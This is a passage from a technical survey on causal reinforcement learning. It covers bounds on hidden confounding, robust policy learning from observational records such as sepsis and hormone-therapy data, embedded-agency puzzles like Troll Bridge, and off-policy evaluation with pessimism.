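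Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model assumes that a person's true odds of treatment differ from the odds calculated from the recorded variables by at most a factor of Γ. In the first hospital example, suppose the drug does nothing. Then the 58% of patients who recovered would have recovered without it. Of these patients, 48% got the drug, compared with 29% of those who didn't recover, so the odds of treatment were 0.93 and 0.40 in the two groups. The odds for all patients were 0.67. The larger discrepancy is a factor of 0.67/0.40 ≈ 1.67, so we can use the records to rule out a useless drug only if Γ is below 1.67.

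| Limit on hidden causes (Γ) | Recovery if everyone gets the drug | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unconfoundedness) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.04 to 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.52 to 0.79 | −0.08 to 0.39 |
| No limit | 0.28 to 0.88 | −0.42 to 0.58 |

Rosenbaum's model compares two patients with each other, so the same hidden cause would have a Γ of 0.93/0.40 ≈ 2.33 in that model. A value that seems reasonable in one model may therefore not be reasonable in the other.

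A weakness of the marginal model is that its limit applies to every person. If doctors would never give the drug to a handful of patients, for a reason that isn't in the records, no finite Γ is correct. Even when a finite Γ is large enough for a few unusual patients, it allows far too much confounding in everyone else.

### Choosing an action from a range

A cautious rule is to replace current practice only if the new policy would be better even in the worst case. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which an agent deploys a policy only if the lower bound on its value exceeds a threshold.

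In the hospital's records, 58% of patients recovered. If Γ is at most 1.5, giving everyone the drug would lead to at least 61% recovering, so the hospital should switch. If Γ could be as high as 2, the lower bound is only 52%, so it should not switch. Without any limit on Γ, the rule never favors giving everyone the same treatment, because the lower bound includes only that treatment's recorded successes, which are already part of the current total. In the pair of hospitals, the one that doesn't stock the drug has a recovery rate of 50%, and giving everyone there the drug would raise this to at least 56%. The other hospital already has a rate of 66%, so under the rule it should carry on as before.

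Sometimes there is no current practice to use as a default. The maximin rule then picks the action with the best worst case. With the assumption-free bounds, that means withholding the drug, because the worst case is 0.30 without it and 0.28 with it. The minimax regret rule picks the action that could lose the least compared with the best alternative. Giving everyone the drug could lose up to 0.42, and withholding it could lose up to 0.58, so this rule picks the drug. The two rules give different answers from the same bounds because maximin compares only the worst cases, even when an action that risks a small loss could also bring a large gain.

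Minimax regret lowers the worst-case loss further by splitting the patients between the treatments. If 58% of them get the drug, the loss is at most 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.24, whichever treatment is better. Choosing the 58% at random would also turn the policy into an experiment. These figures assume the ends of the range are known, but a real agent has to estimate them. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Yata (2025) showed how to solve the minimax-regret problem exactly for finite samples in a wide class of such cases.

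### Confounding-robust policy improvement

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, developed a method that uses confounded records to learn a policy that treats different people differently. It starts from a baseline policy, such as the current standard of care, and an inverse-probability weight for each patient. If the usual weight is W, the marginal sensitivity model implies that the true weight lies between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1). For any candidate policy, an algorithm finds the weights within these ranges that make the policy look worst compared with the baseline. The method then picks the policy that does best in this worst-case comparison.

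The baseline is one of the candidates, and its loss relative to itself is zero under any weights. The chosen policy therefore does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the sample grows. This guarantee requires overlap and a Γ large enough to cover the real confounding.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study alongside its trial of hormone therapy. They learned policies from data on 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated the policies on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for therapy, which stood in for its other benefits. The results depended on the size of the bonus.

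- With a small bonus, it was probably best to treat nobody. The robust method stayed close to that baseline, while standard methods did harm.
- With a moderate bonus, standard methods still did harm. The robust method improved on the baseline for some values of Γ, mostly by treating younger women.
- With a large bonus, nearly everyone benefited from treatment, and the robust method did worse than a standard one because it treated too few women.

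As the last result shows, the guarantee protects against doing worse than the baseline but not against missing an improvement. Some of this caution is avoidable. Kallus and Zhou also tried a budget that limits the total deviation of the weights, for cases where only a few patients are exceptional, and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives tighter bounds from the same sensitivity model. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) drops the baseline and maximises the worst-case outcome itself, which is the maximin rule applied to whole policies.

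### Sequences of decisions

Confounding gets worse when an agent makes many decisions in a row. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which actions have no effect and success depends only on whether a single hidden coin toss lands heads. The person who chose the logged actions acted 55% of the time on heads and 45% on tails, which corresponds to Γ = 1.5 in Rosenbaum's sense. After one decision, the success rate is 55% in the cases where the person acted and 45% in the others. After ten decisions, it is 88% in the cases where the person acted every time and 12% in those where the person never did.

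Useful bounds therefore need a further restriction. Namkoong and colleagues assume that a hidden cause affects only one known decision. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded information, while later treatment mostly follows protocols based on recorded measurements. They simulated sepsis records with a Γ of 5 at the first decision. With their method, they could confirm that starting antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound failed at 1.75. Anyone applying the method to real records would have to defend the assumption that the later decisions were unconfounded.

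*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that allows a hidden cause at every step, provided that the hidden causes at one step do not depend on those at earlier steps. When the method was applied to real sepsis records with a limit between 1.4 and 2.5, the recommended treatment shifted from large amounts of fluid towards drugs that raise blood pressure, in line with earlier clinical meta-analyses.

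Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) don't use Γ in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns Atari games by watching another player, but it can't see everything that player sees. In Pong, for example, the player hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The opponent is hidden from the program, so shots to the centre look better than they are.

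To value an action, the program uses the recorded result whenever the player took that action. Whenever the player did something else, the program assumes that the action would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible next state. For a single yes-or-no outcome, this is Manski's lower bound. Namkoong and colleagues consider such bounds too conservative to show that one action is better than another, and the range of possible differences between two actions does always include zero. But the program can choose an action without proving that it is better, and across twelve games it consistently beat the standard algorithm wherever there was hidden confounding.

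It may do less well when the player in the log is bad. The lower bound gives an action credit only for the successes it had in the log, so it favours actions the player took often. In the hospital example, it would withhold the drug. (Many other methods are also wary of rarely tried actions, but because data on them are sparse.)

### Who sets the limit?

The data don't determine Γ, because every value above the true one fits the records equally well, and so do many values below it. Analysts usually benchmark Γ by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and seeing how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone therapy records, Kallus and Zhou found that leaving out a variable mostly multiplied the odds by between 0.8 and 1.2, though leaving out age changed them more. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to Γ = 1.2, and they suggest choosing a value by comparing policies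 in this way.

Benchmarking works best for showing that a finding is fragile. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) applied it to records of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart of a critically ill patient to take measurements. The records suggested that the procedure reduced survival at 30 days. But a hidden cause could account for this result even if it were less strongly related to the choice of treatment than most individual recorded variables were, so no conclusion was possible.

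If a finding survives the benchmarks, that is weaker evidence. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns that benchmarks put no limit on the real confounder without the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded variables. Hospitals record age and blood pressure because these are easy to record, but a doctor's impression that a patient is about to get worse may matter more.

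Namkoong and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. Another option is to report the value of Γ at which the conclusion changes and let readers judge whether such a hidden cause is plausible. For smoking, the answer was obvious. For the hospital's drug, the recommendation changes at 1.67, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the limit should be 1.5 or 2, so whoever sets the limit in effect decides whether the hospital switches. A company that wants to sell a treatment system has a reason to prefer 1.5, so it would be safer for the doctors to choose the limit before anyone calculates which policy that limit favours.

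## Does it matter who chose the actions in the log?

Whether hidden causes distort a log depends on what information the person or program choosing the actions had and how much of it the log includes. When doctors chose the treatments, it is hard to set a limit on the effect of hidden causes because nobody can list everything a doctor noticed. If a program chose them, its engineers may be able to list every input it received.

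*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates this with a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. An autopilot steers by the same camera images that go into the log, with some random variation. A skipper feels the current and steers against it. Suppose the current carries the boat 10 metres east on half of all trips, and turning the rudder always moves it 10 metres west. The skipper turns the rudder only when she feels the current, while the autopilot, which can't detect the current, turns it on a random half of trips.

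| Who steered | Average position after turning the rudder | Average position otherwise | Apparent effect of the rudder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | On course | On course | None |
| Autopilot | 5 m west | 5 m east | 10 m west |

Although the skipper is always on course, the rudder appears to have no effect in her log. The rudder's actual effect is visible in the log of the autopilot, which misses its course on half of all trips.

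### When a log shows the effect of acting

Let h be everything recorded before an action, and suppose the chooser picked the action using only h and some independent randomness, such as a random number generator. *Counterfactual World Models* includes a proof that, for any action the chooser might have taken after h,

P(y | h, a) = P(y | h, do(a))

Among cases with the same h, the actions differ only because of the random numbers, which are unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Hidden causes such as the current therefore don't bias the comparison, however strongly they affect the outcome. This is unconfoundedness again, but here someone can check it by reading the program and its logging code.

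The randomness also has to be independent of the outcome. A program that experiments only when traffic is light meets this condition if the log includes the traffic, but not otherwise. Overlap is a separate requirement, because an autopilot that never turns hard leaves no data on hard turns.

| Kind of log | Can a hidden cause distort it? | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own, with every input kept | No | Compare cases with the same inputs |
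| The agent's own, with some inputs lost | Yes, if a lost input helps predict the outcome | Recover the inputs, or treat the log like a stranger's |
| That of someone with private knowledge | Yes, if the knowledge helps predict the outcome | Look for a natural experiment, or calculate bounds |
| A complete log, for an agent that will see less once deployed | No, if the analysis uses the whole log | Keep the extra variables in the analysis |

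### The agent's own log

Schulte and Poupart argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) that an agent learning from its own actions doesn't need a causal model to predict their effects. The agent chooses its actions based on what it observes, so it observes every cause of those actions except its own randomness. This means no unobserved factor can influence both its actions and its rewards. The argument also applies to an agent that learns from the stored experience of its earlier versions, provided all versions received the same kinds of input.

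The paper's example is a player in a game like hockey or soccer. The player and the opposing goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. When close to the goal, the player shoots only if healthy, and a shot goes in only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper isn't. A healthy player who keeps track of their own condition finds that half of these shots score, which is also their chance of scoring if they decide to shoot.

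A coach who doesn't know about the injuries also sees half of the shots go in. But if the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would go in, because the injured half of the players, who would otherwise choose not to shoot, would have no chance of scoring.

The player's own log isn't confounded, but it still lacks overlap, because injured players never shoot.

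Schulte and Poupart note that somebody else's log can also be safe if the learner sees everything the other person saw. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, first learned from the games of human masters, and a Go board has no hidden pieces. (Even there, the share of games won after a given move could mislead. Stronger players choose different moves and also play the rest of the game better, and the board doesn't show how strong they are.)

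The argument holds only if the agent has access to the causes of its own actions. A program has its inputs while it runs, but its log may not keep them. Suppose a customer-service agent calls in a specialist because, three messages earlier, the customer threatened to leave. If the log stores only the latest message, the threat becomes a hidden confounder, even though the agent itself made the decision. This happened with Facebook's advertising system, which chose the ads itself. The researchers who later studied the ads lacked most of the predictions the system had used to choose them.

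Storing the probability with which the agent chose each action partly solves this problem. Inverse probability weighting needs only that probability, so it can still recover average effects after the inputs are gone. This doesn't work if the agent follows a fixed rule, because every probability is then zero or one.

Even a complete log doesn't show what another action would have done on a particular occasion. *Counterfactual World Models* proposes approximating this for physical systems by adding the predicted difference between the two actions' outcomes to the observed outcome. Suppose the boat ended up 10 metres east without turning, and the predictions from the autopilot's log are 5 metres east without turning and 5 metres west with it. The predicted difference is 10 metres west, so turning would have put the boat exactly on course. This works because the current adds the same push whatever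 the rudder does. On four simulated systems, the method explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38–46% for the ordinary predictions. It can fail when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as a worn motor does.

### When the deployed agent sees less

Schulte and Poupart adapt an example in which an agent learns to drive from drone footage. The drivers in the footage braked partly because they saw the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone didn't record. The lights are therefore a hidden confounder for the agent. If the agent's own car can't detect tail lights either, it can't follow a rule like "brake when the lights come on".

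Sometimes the log contains the variable but the deployed agent won't be able to use it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, give the example of a medical tool trained on records that include patients' socioeconomic status. The hospital may forbid the tool to use that information in order to prevent discrimination. In other cases, the information may be unavailable when the tool has to decide.

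Developers commonly drop such variables from the training data because the tool can't use them. This can turn a sound log into a confounded one. In the earlier hospital example, half of the patients are severe cases, and a drug raises recovery from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 60% to 70% in mild ones. Suppose the doctors instead give the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and the log includes severity but this information won't be available to the tool.

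| Per 100 patients | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Correct weight | Weight if the analyst drops severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 severe | 40 | 16 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| 50 mild | 10 | 7 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Estimated recoveries if all 100 were treated | | | 55 | 46 |

The correct figure is 55. Similar calculations for treating nobody give 45 if they include severity and 54 if they leave it out, so an analyst who left it out would conclude that the drug does harm.

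Kim and colleagues' solution is to let the new policy depend only on what the tool will see, while still using the full record to calculate how likely the doctors were to choose each action. With X for the variables the tool will have and U for those it won't, the weight for one decision is:

(probability of the action under the new policy, given X) / (probability under the old policy, given X and U)

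For a series of decisions, the method multiplies the weights for each decision together, and X and U include the earlier history. It assumes unconfoundedness and overlap in the full log.

This removes the bias but doesn't give the tool the missing information. Suppose instead that the drug lowers recovery in mild cases from 60% to 50%. A doctor who knows severity can treat only the severe cases, and 50% of all patients will recover. With a tool that lacks this information, at most 45% will recover, whether it treats everyone or nobody. Since the log contains severity, the hospital can estimate this 5-point gap before deployment. Kim and colleagues suggest using half of the log to learn one policy with the variable and one without, and the other half to compare them. The hospital can then decide whether the variable is worth collecting.

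### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

Developers can train a model to predict what an expert will do next and then have it act on its own predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) how this can go wrong if the expert knew something the model doesn't.

In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that watches her learns, correctly, that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

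When the model has to choose, it gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1. When the expert picked box 1, the pick proved that the prize was there. If the model treats its own pick as the same evidence, it will assign a probability of 1 to finding the prize, although the real chance is still one half. It would do the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

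The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it. A random draw caused the model's choice. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which means leaving out one term when updating beliefs. Write θ for the hidden cause, a for the action and o for what the model then observes:

- After an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- After the model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

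With the second formula, the model still gives each box a 50% chance of containing the prize after it chooses one. Once it opens that box and finds a frog, the other box's chance rises to 100%.

In that example, looking inside the box once ends the delusion, but with noisier feedback it can last. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, in this case five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

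Suppose the model tries machine 3 and loses. The best machine loses 25% of the time and the others lose 75% of the time, so the loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, to a third. But an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best than if machine 1 were. A model that treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2, and becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best each time it loses on it.

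In one of the three simulated runs, a model of this kind chose machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, the model settled on machine 2. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly choosing machine 1.

The remedy requires the model to keep track of which actions were its own. It matters most when observations reveal little about the hidden cause, since clear evidence soon outweighs the mistake. (Training a model to make this distinction is harder when the expert is available only in recordings.)

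### When the agent's inclination is evidence

An agent's own choice can be evidence about a hidden cause that influenced it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines whose lights sometimes blink. Without realising it, gamblers favour one machine or the other depending on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The machines detect both conditions and adjust their payouts to exploit these habits.

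| Gambler and lights | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, not blinking | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors check this by assigning gamblers to machines at random and find that each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing at random, because they compare the machines' average payouts, which are equal.

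Combining the two sets of data reveals a better strategy. Half of the gamblers whom the inspectors assign to machine 2 wanted to play it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. The other half wanted to play machine 1. If they win a share x of the time, then:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x, so x = 0.45

The same calculation works for machine 1. A gambler should therefore notice which machine she wants to play and then play the other one, which triples her chance of winning. She doesn't need to know about the lights or the sensors.

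The general rule is to compare actions among cases with the same inclination and choose the action a that maximises E[Y(a) | inclination]. With more than two actions, the subtraction above no longer gives all of these expected values. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl suggest stopping agents just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and randomising actions among those with the same intended action. Policies that use the agent's intended action are now one of the main topics in Bareinboim and colleagues' introduction to causal reinforcement learning.

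This is consistent with the advice to models in the two-box example, because drink and lights influence what a gambler wants to play, whereas nothing about the prize influences the model's random pick. The casino also shows a limit of Schulte and Poupart's argument, because the gamblers don't know the causes of their own choices. Recording each gambler's inclination solves the problem if the final choice then depends only on that record and a random draw.

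Knowing which action a program is inclined to take adds nothing if all its inputs are in the log, since the inclination can be worked out from them. Knowing people's inclinations could help when a program takes over from them. For example, a hospital could ask doctors which treatment they would have chosen and give their answers to the program, which might then benefit from impressions the doctors can't put into words.

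### Actions the agent never takes

Even with a complete log, an agent may never take some actions, and for those the formula P(y | h, a) = P(y, a | h) / P(a | h) gives zero divided by zero. For rare actions, the formula magnifies small errors. Suppose an agent takes an action 1% of the time, and its estimate of how often the action and a success occur together is off by 0.2 percentage points. Dividing by 1% turns this into an error of 20 percentage points in the action's estimated success rate.

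The do-operator describes something outside the system setting the action, but an agent can be part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties such agents face. An agent that can reason about its own program might work out from its code what it is going to do. To ask what would happen if it did something else, it would then have to assume something it knows to be false.

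#### The five-and-ten problem

MIRI, the research institute where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. Suppose its program searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, then takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore reason as follows:

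1. Suppose S has a proof. Then the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It won't take the $10, so the second half is true because its condition is false.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that if step 4 can be proved for a statement, the statement itself can be proved. The agent can prove step 4, so given enough time it will find a proof of S and take the $5. Its reasoning is logically valid, but it makes a mistake by using S to predict what would happen if it took the $10. Researchers call this a spurious counterfactual.

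Learning agents can make a similar mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses an agent that gets its probabilities from a simulated betting market, where the traders are small programs. One trader can bet so heavily against an action that the agent avoids it. The market cancels bets about actions the agent doesn't take, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. In the same way, the hospital that stopped using a good drug got no new results that could correct its false belief.

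#### Forced exploration

One proposed fix is to give every action some chance of happening. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. A consistent agent can then never prove which action it will take, which blocks the argument above. A learning agent can instead take a random action a small share of the time. If it sometimes takes the $10, it will see that it gets $10, and a trader who bets otherwise will lose money.

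*Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski that credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, gives a case where this fails. An agent gains 10 points by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying where it is. But a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, which includes random exploration, and the agent then loses 10 points. The agent can cross safely if it does so because crossing seems the best choice.

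If an agent crosses the bridge only when exploring, every crossing in its log ends in an explosion. Explosions are the true effect of crossing at random, but not of crossing on purpose. Recording which crossings were exploratory wouldn't help, because the log contains no others to compare them with. An ordinary learning agent can avoid this problem if it starts out optimistic, since it will cross on purpose and discover that doing so is safe.

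An agent that reasons about itself can't rely on optimism. Suppose it has a proof that crossing loses 10 points, but it crosses anyway. Crossing didn't look best, so the agent must have been exploring, or its logic must be inconsistent. The troll punishes it in either case, so crossing does lose 10 points. This argument shows that the claim is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. According to Demski, an agent that uses the betting-market method might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each time, and then stop permanently when it discovers this argument.

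*Musings on Exploration* argues that this test is unfair because the troll punishes randomised experiments, which are among the best ways to learn about causes. Almost any method of exploration would have a troll that defeats it, and a troll might also defeat a person who crosses because they feel like trying something unusual. Demski doesn't claim that such cases are common, and uses the example to test theories of how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take.

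Less extreme versions seem quite possible. Suppose a company places occasional random orders with a new supplier to see how good it is. If the supplier recognises these orders as trials and takes special care with them, the company will expect better service than it would get as a regular customer.

Another objection to forced exploration, from *Musings on Exploration*, is that an agent that never stops trying random actions will eventually try a disastrous one, such as overwriting its own code. The agent should instead explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it and doesn't expect irreversible harm. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a method that doesn't need exploration steps, but the method optimises each choice separately and doesn't naturally handle a series of choices.

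## Can an agent learn a better policy from logs alone?

In the best case, the log has no hidden confounders because whoever chose the actions used only recorded information. Learning a better policy is still hard when an agent makes many decisions in a row. A new policy leads to situations that the old one rarely reached, so the log may contain little data about them.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another policy would perform. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) divides the main methods into importance weighting, direct methods that estimate a value function, and doubly robust methods that combine the two.

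Importance weighting applies inverse probability weighting to whole sequences of actions. Let b be the logging policy, which chose the actions in the log, and let π be the policy under evaluation. Each record gets the weight

w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The estimated value of π is the average of w × R over all records, where R is a record's total reward. A record therefore counts for more if π was more likely than b to choose its actions. With enough data, this gives the right answer.

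The amount of data needed can become impractically large when sequences are long. Suppose the logging policy chose between two actions by coin flip at each of 20 steps, and the new policy is a fixed 20-step plan. A record matches the plan with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching record gets a weight of about a million and every other record gets zero, so a log of ten million records would contain about ten useful ones.

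Smaller changes to the policy are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chose one of the actions 60% of the time instead of 50%, each step would multiply a record's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 20 steps, 100 weighted records would give about as precise an estimate as 46 equally weighted ones.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem in hospital records of sepsis. Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and each treatment into five dose levels, giving 25 possible combinations per step. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly what a learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Their stays were also unusually short,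 at 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 patients.

#### Fitted value functions

A direct method doesn't need records that match the whole plan. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. This function satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) | s, a]

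where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Fitted Q-evaluation starts with a guess for Q and calculates r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) for every logged step. It then fits a function that predicts these numbers from s and a, uses this function as the new guess, and repeats.

Suppose two doctors each see a random half of a hospital's patients, treating them once in the morning and once in the evening.

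| | Patients stable by evening | Recovery rate of stable patients | Recovery rate of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80% | 50% | 44% |
| Doctor B | 40% | 90% | 48% |

Patients who are not stable by evening recover 20% of the time with either doctor. Nobody received A's morning treatment followed by B's evening treatment, so importance weighting over whole sequences can't evaluate this combination, but a value function learned from the log can. A's morning treatment makes 80% of patients stable, and stable patients recover 90% of the time with B's evening treatment. The combination should therefore cure 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of patients, many more than either doctor does.

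This calculation assumes that "stable" records everything about a patient that matters in the evening. If A's morning treatment leaves patients stable but exhausted, B's 90% may not apply to them.

#### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimate that Bian and colleagues describe is

V(π) = E[V^π(S₁)] + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ω(S, A) × (R + γ V^π(S′) − Q^π(S, A))]

Here R is the reward for a single step and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s. The weight ω(s, a) is the ratio of how often π would be in state s and take action a to how often this happens in the log. The first term is the direct estimate, and the second corrects it using the value function's errors on logged steps. As with a single decision, the result is right if either the value function or the weights are right. Each weight applies to a single step, so nobody in the log needs to have followed the entire plan.

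### Why untried actions look too good

All of these methods need coverage, meaning the log must contain every action the new policy would take, in the states where it would take it. The two doctors' records covered the combined policy because some stable patients had received B's evening treatment.

When the log contains little data on some actions, an agent that looks for the best policy tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions each succeed half the time, and the log contains 10,000 trials of one and four trials of each of the others. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the nine rare actions succeeded in three or more of its four trials. An agent that picks the action with the highest success rate will therefore almost always pick a rare one and expect it to work at least 75% of the time.

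This error spreads through a series of decisions. A state's estimated value depends on the best action available in the next state, so an overestimate there also raises the estimated value of every state that leads to it. If an action has never been tried in a state, its estimated value is pure extrapolation, and the log has no data to correct it.

Gottesman and colleagues gave a policy 100 points when a patient survived and −100 when a patient died, with later outcomes counting for less. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 points. A policy that saved everyone would be worth about 50 if stays remained as long as before, but a model fitted to the records estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. They also noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many died anyway. The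 records had no data on similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm favored minimal treatment because it had no recorded deaths among such patients.

### Pessimism

A common remedy is pessimism, which judges each policy by the worst result that the data leave plausible. Let C be the set of models of the world that the log hasn't ruled out, and let V_M(π) be the value of policy π in model M. The agent chooses

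π̂ = argmax_π min_{M ∈ C} V_M(π)

If C contains the true model, then for every policy π,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − min_{M ∈ C} V_M(π)

This holds because π̂'s true value is at least its worst case, which is at least as high as π's worst case. The right-hand side, the gap between π's true value and its worst case, is small when the log covers π well. So the chosen policy is about as good as the best policy that the log covers well. A large log covers the logging policy, so the agent should do at least about as well as that policy, and it may do much better by combining the best decisions from different records.

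In the example with ten actions, a standard 95% lower bound on the success rate is 48% for the common action but only 19% for a rare action that succeeded in all four trials. The agent therefore chooses the common action, and would do so even if the rare action really worked 90% of the time.

A simpler precaution is to rule out untried actions. The policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) can't recommend vasopressors in any state where the doctors never used them. This also gives it fewer chances to choose differently from the doctors, or to improve on their decisions.

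### What the lower bounds rule out

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys how much data such guarantees require. The amount grows with a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the target policy would visit some situations than the log does. It also grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If the target policy would visit a situation that never appears in the log, the coefficient is infinite, and no algorithm can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

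Good coverage isn't always enough either. In ordinary prediction problems, a learner with enough data will succeed if the functions it can choose from include the right one, a condition called realizability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that coverage and realizability together don't guarantee efficient learning from logs, as Chen and Jiang had conjectured in 2019. In some problems that meet both conditions, the number of records needed grows as a power of the number of possible states. For example, a patient described by 44 high-or-low measurements could be in any of about 18 trillion states.

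So a well-covered log and a large enough neural network don't guarantee a good policy. Learning may still succeed on particular problems, but proving that it will requires stronger assumptions. One is Bellman completeness, which requires that putting any function the learner can represent into the right-hand side of the equation for Q gives another function it can represent. Steier notes that this is rarely possible to check in practice.

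Another limit applies to systems that imitate the log. Some robot controllers first predict what will happen next and then infer which action goes with that future. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved that a perfectly trained controller of this kind chooses each action as often as one that copies the demonstrator directly. With h for the history, y for the future and a for the action, this follows from

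Σ_y P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

Predicting the future may make training easier, but a controller can improve on the demonstrator only by comparing what would happen under different actions.

### World models and roads not taken

A learned world model compares actions by predicting what would follow from each, so an agent can plan without trying them first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Frontier* that a world model can be exact about everything the agent visits while the effects of untried actions remain undetermined.

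Their proof uses a small invented world, which we can picture as a delivery van choosing among three roads. The van's world model predicts a traffic jam on all three. Its planner compares only roads A and B, and takes A if they look equally good. Road A is always jammed, so the van is late every day and the model's predictions about its trips are always correct. Road C is always clear, but the planner never considers it.

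The log doesn't show how often road B is clear. If it is clear on 70% of days, a correct world model would have led the planner to choose it. The model's error then accounts for 70 percentage points of lost punctuality, and the planner's failure to consider C accounts for the other 30. If B is always jammed, the planner's failure accounts for all 100. The log is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it whether to repair the model or the planner. Zhu and colleagues proved that any estimate of the planner's share can be wrong by at least half of the total loss, however long the log is. Driving down road B on enough days would show how much of the loss each one caused.

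They also simulated 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in the effect of one untried action. The source of the failure was identified from passive records 50.25% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Targeted tests of the untried action raised this to 100%.

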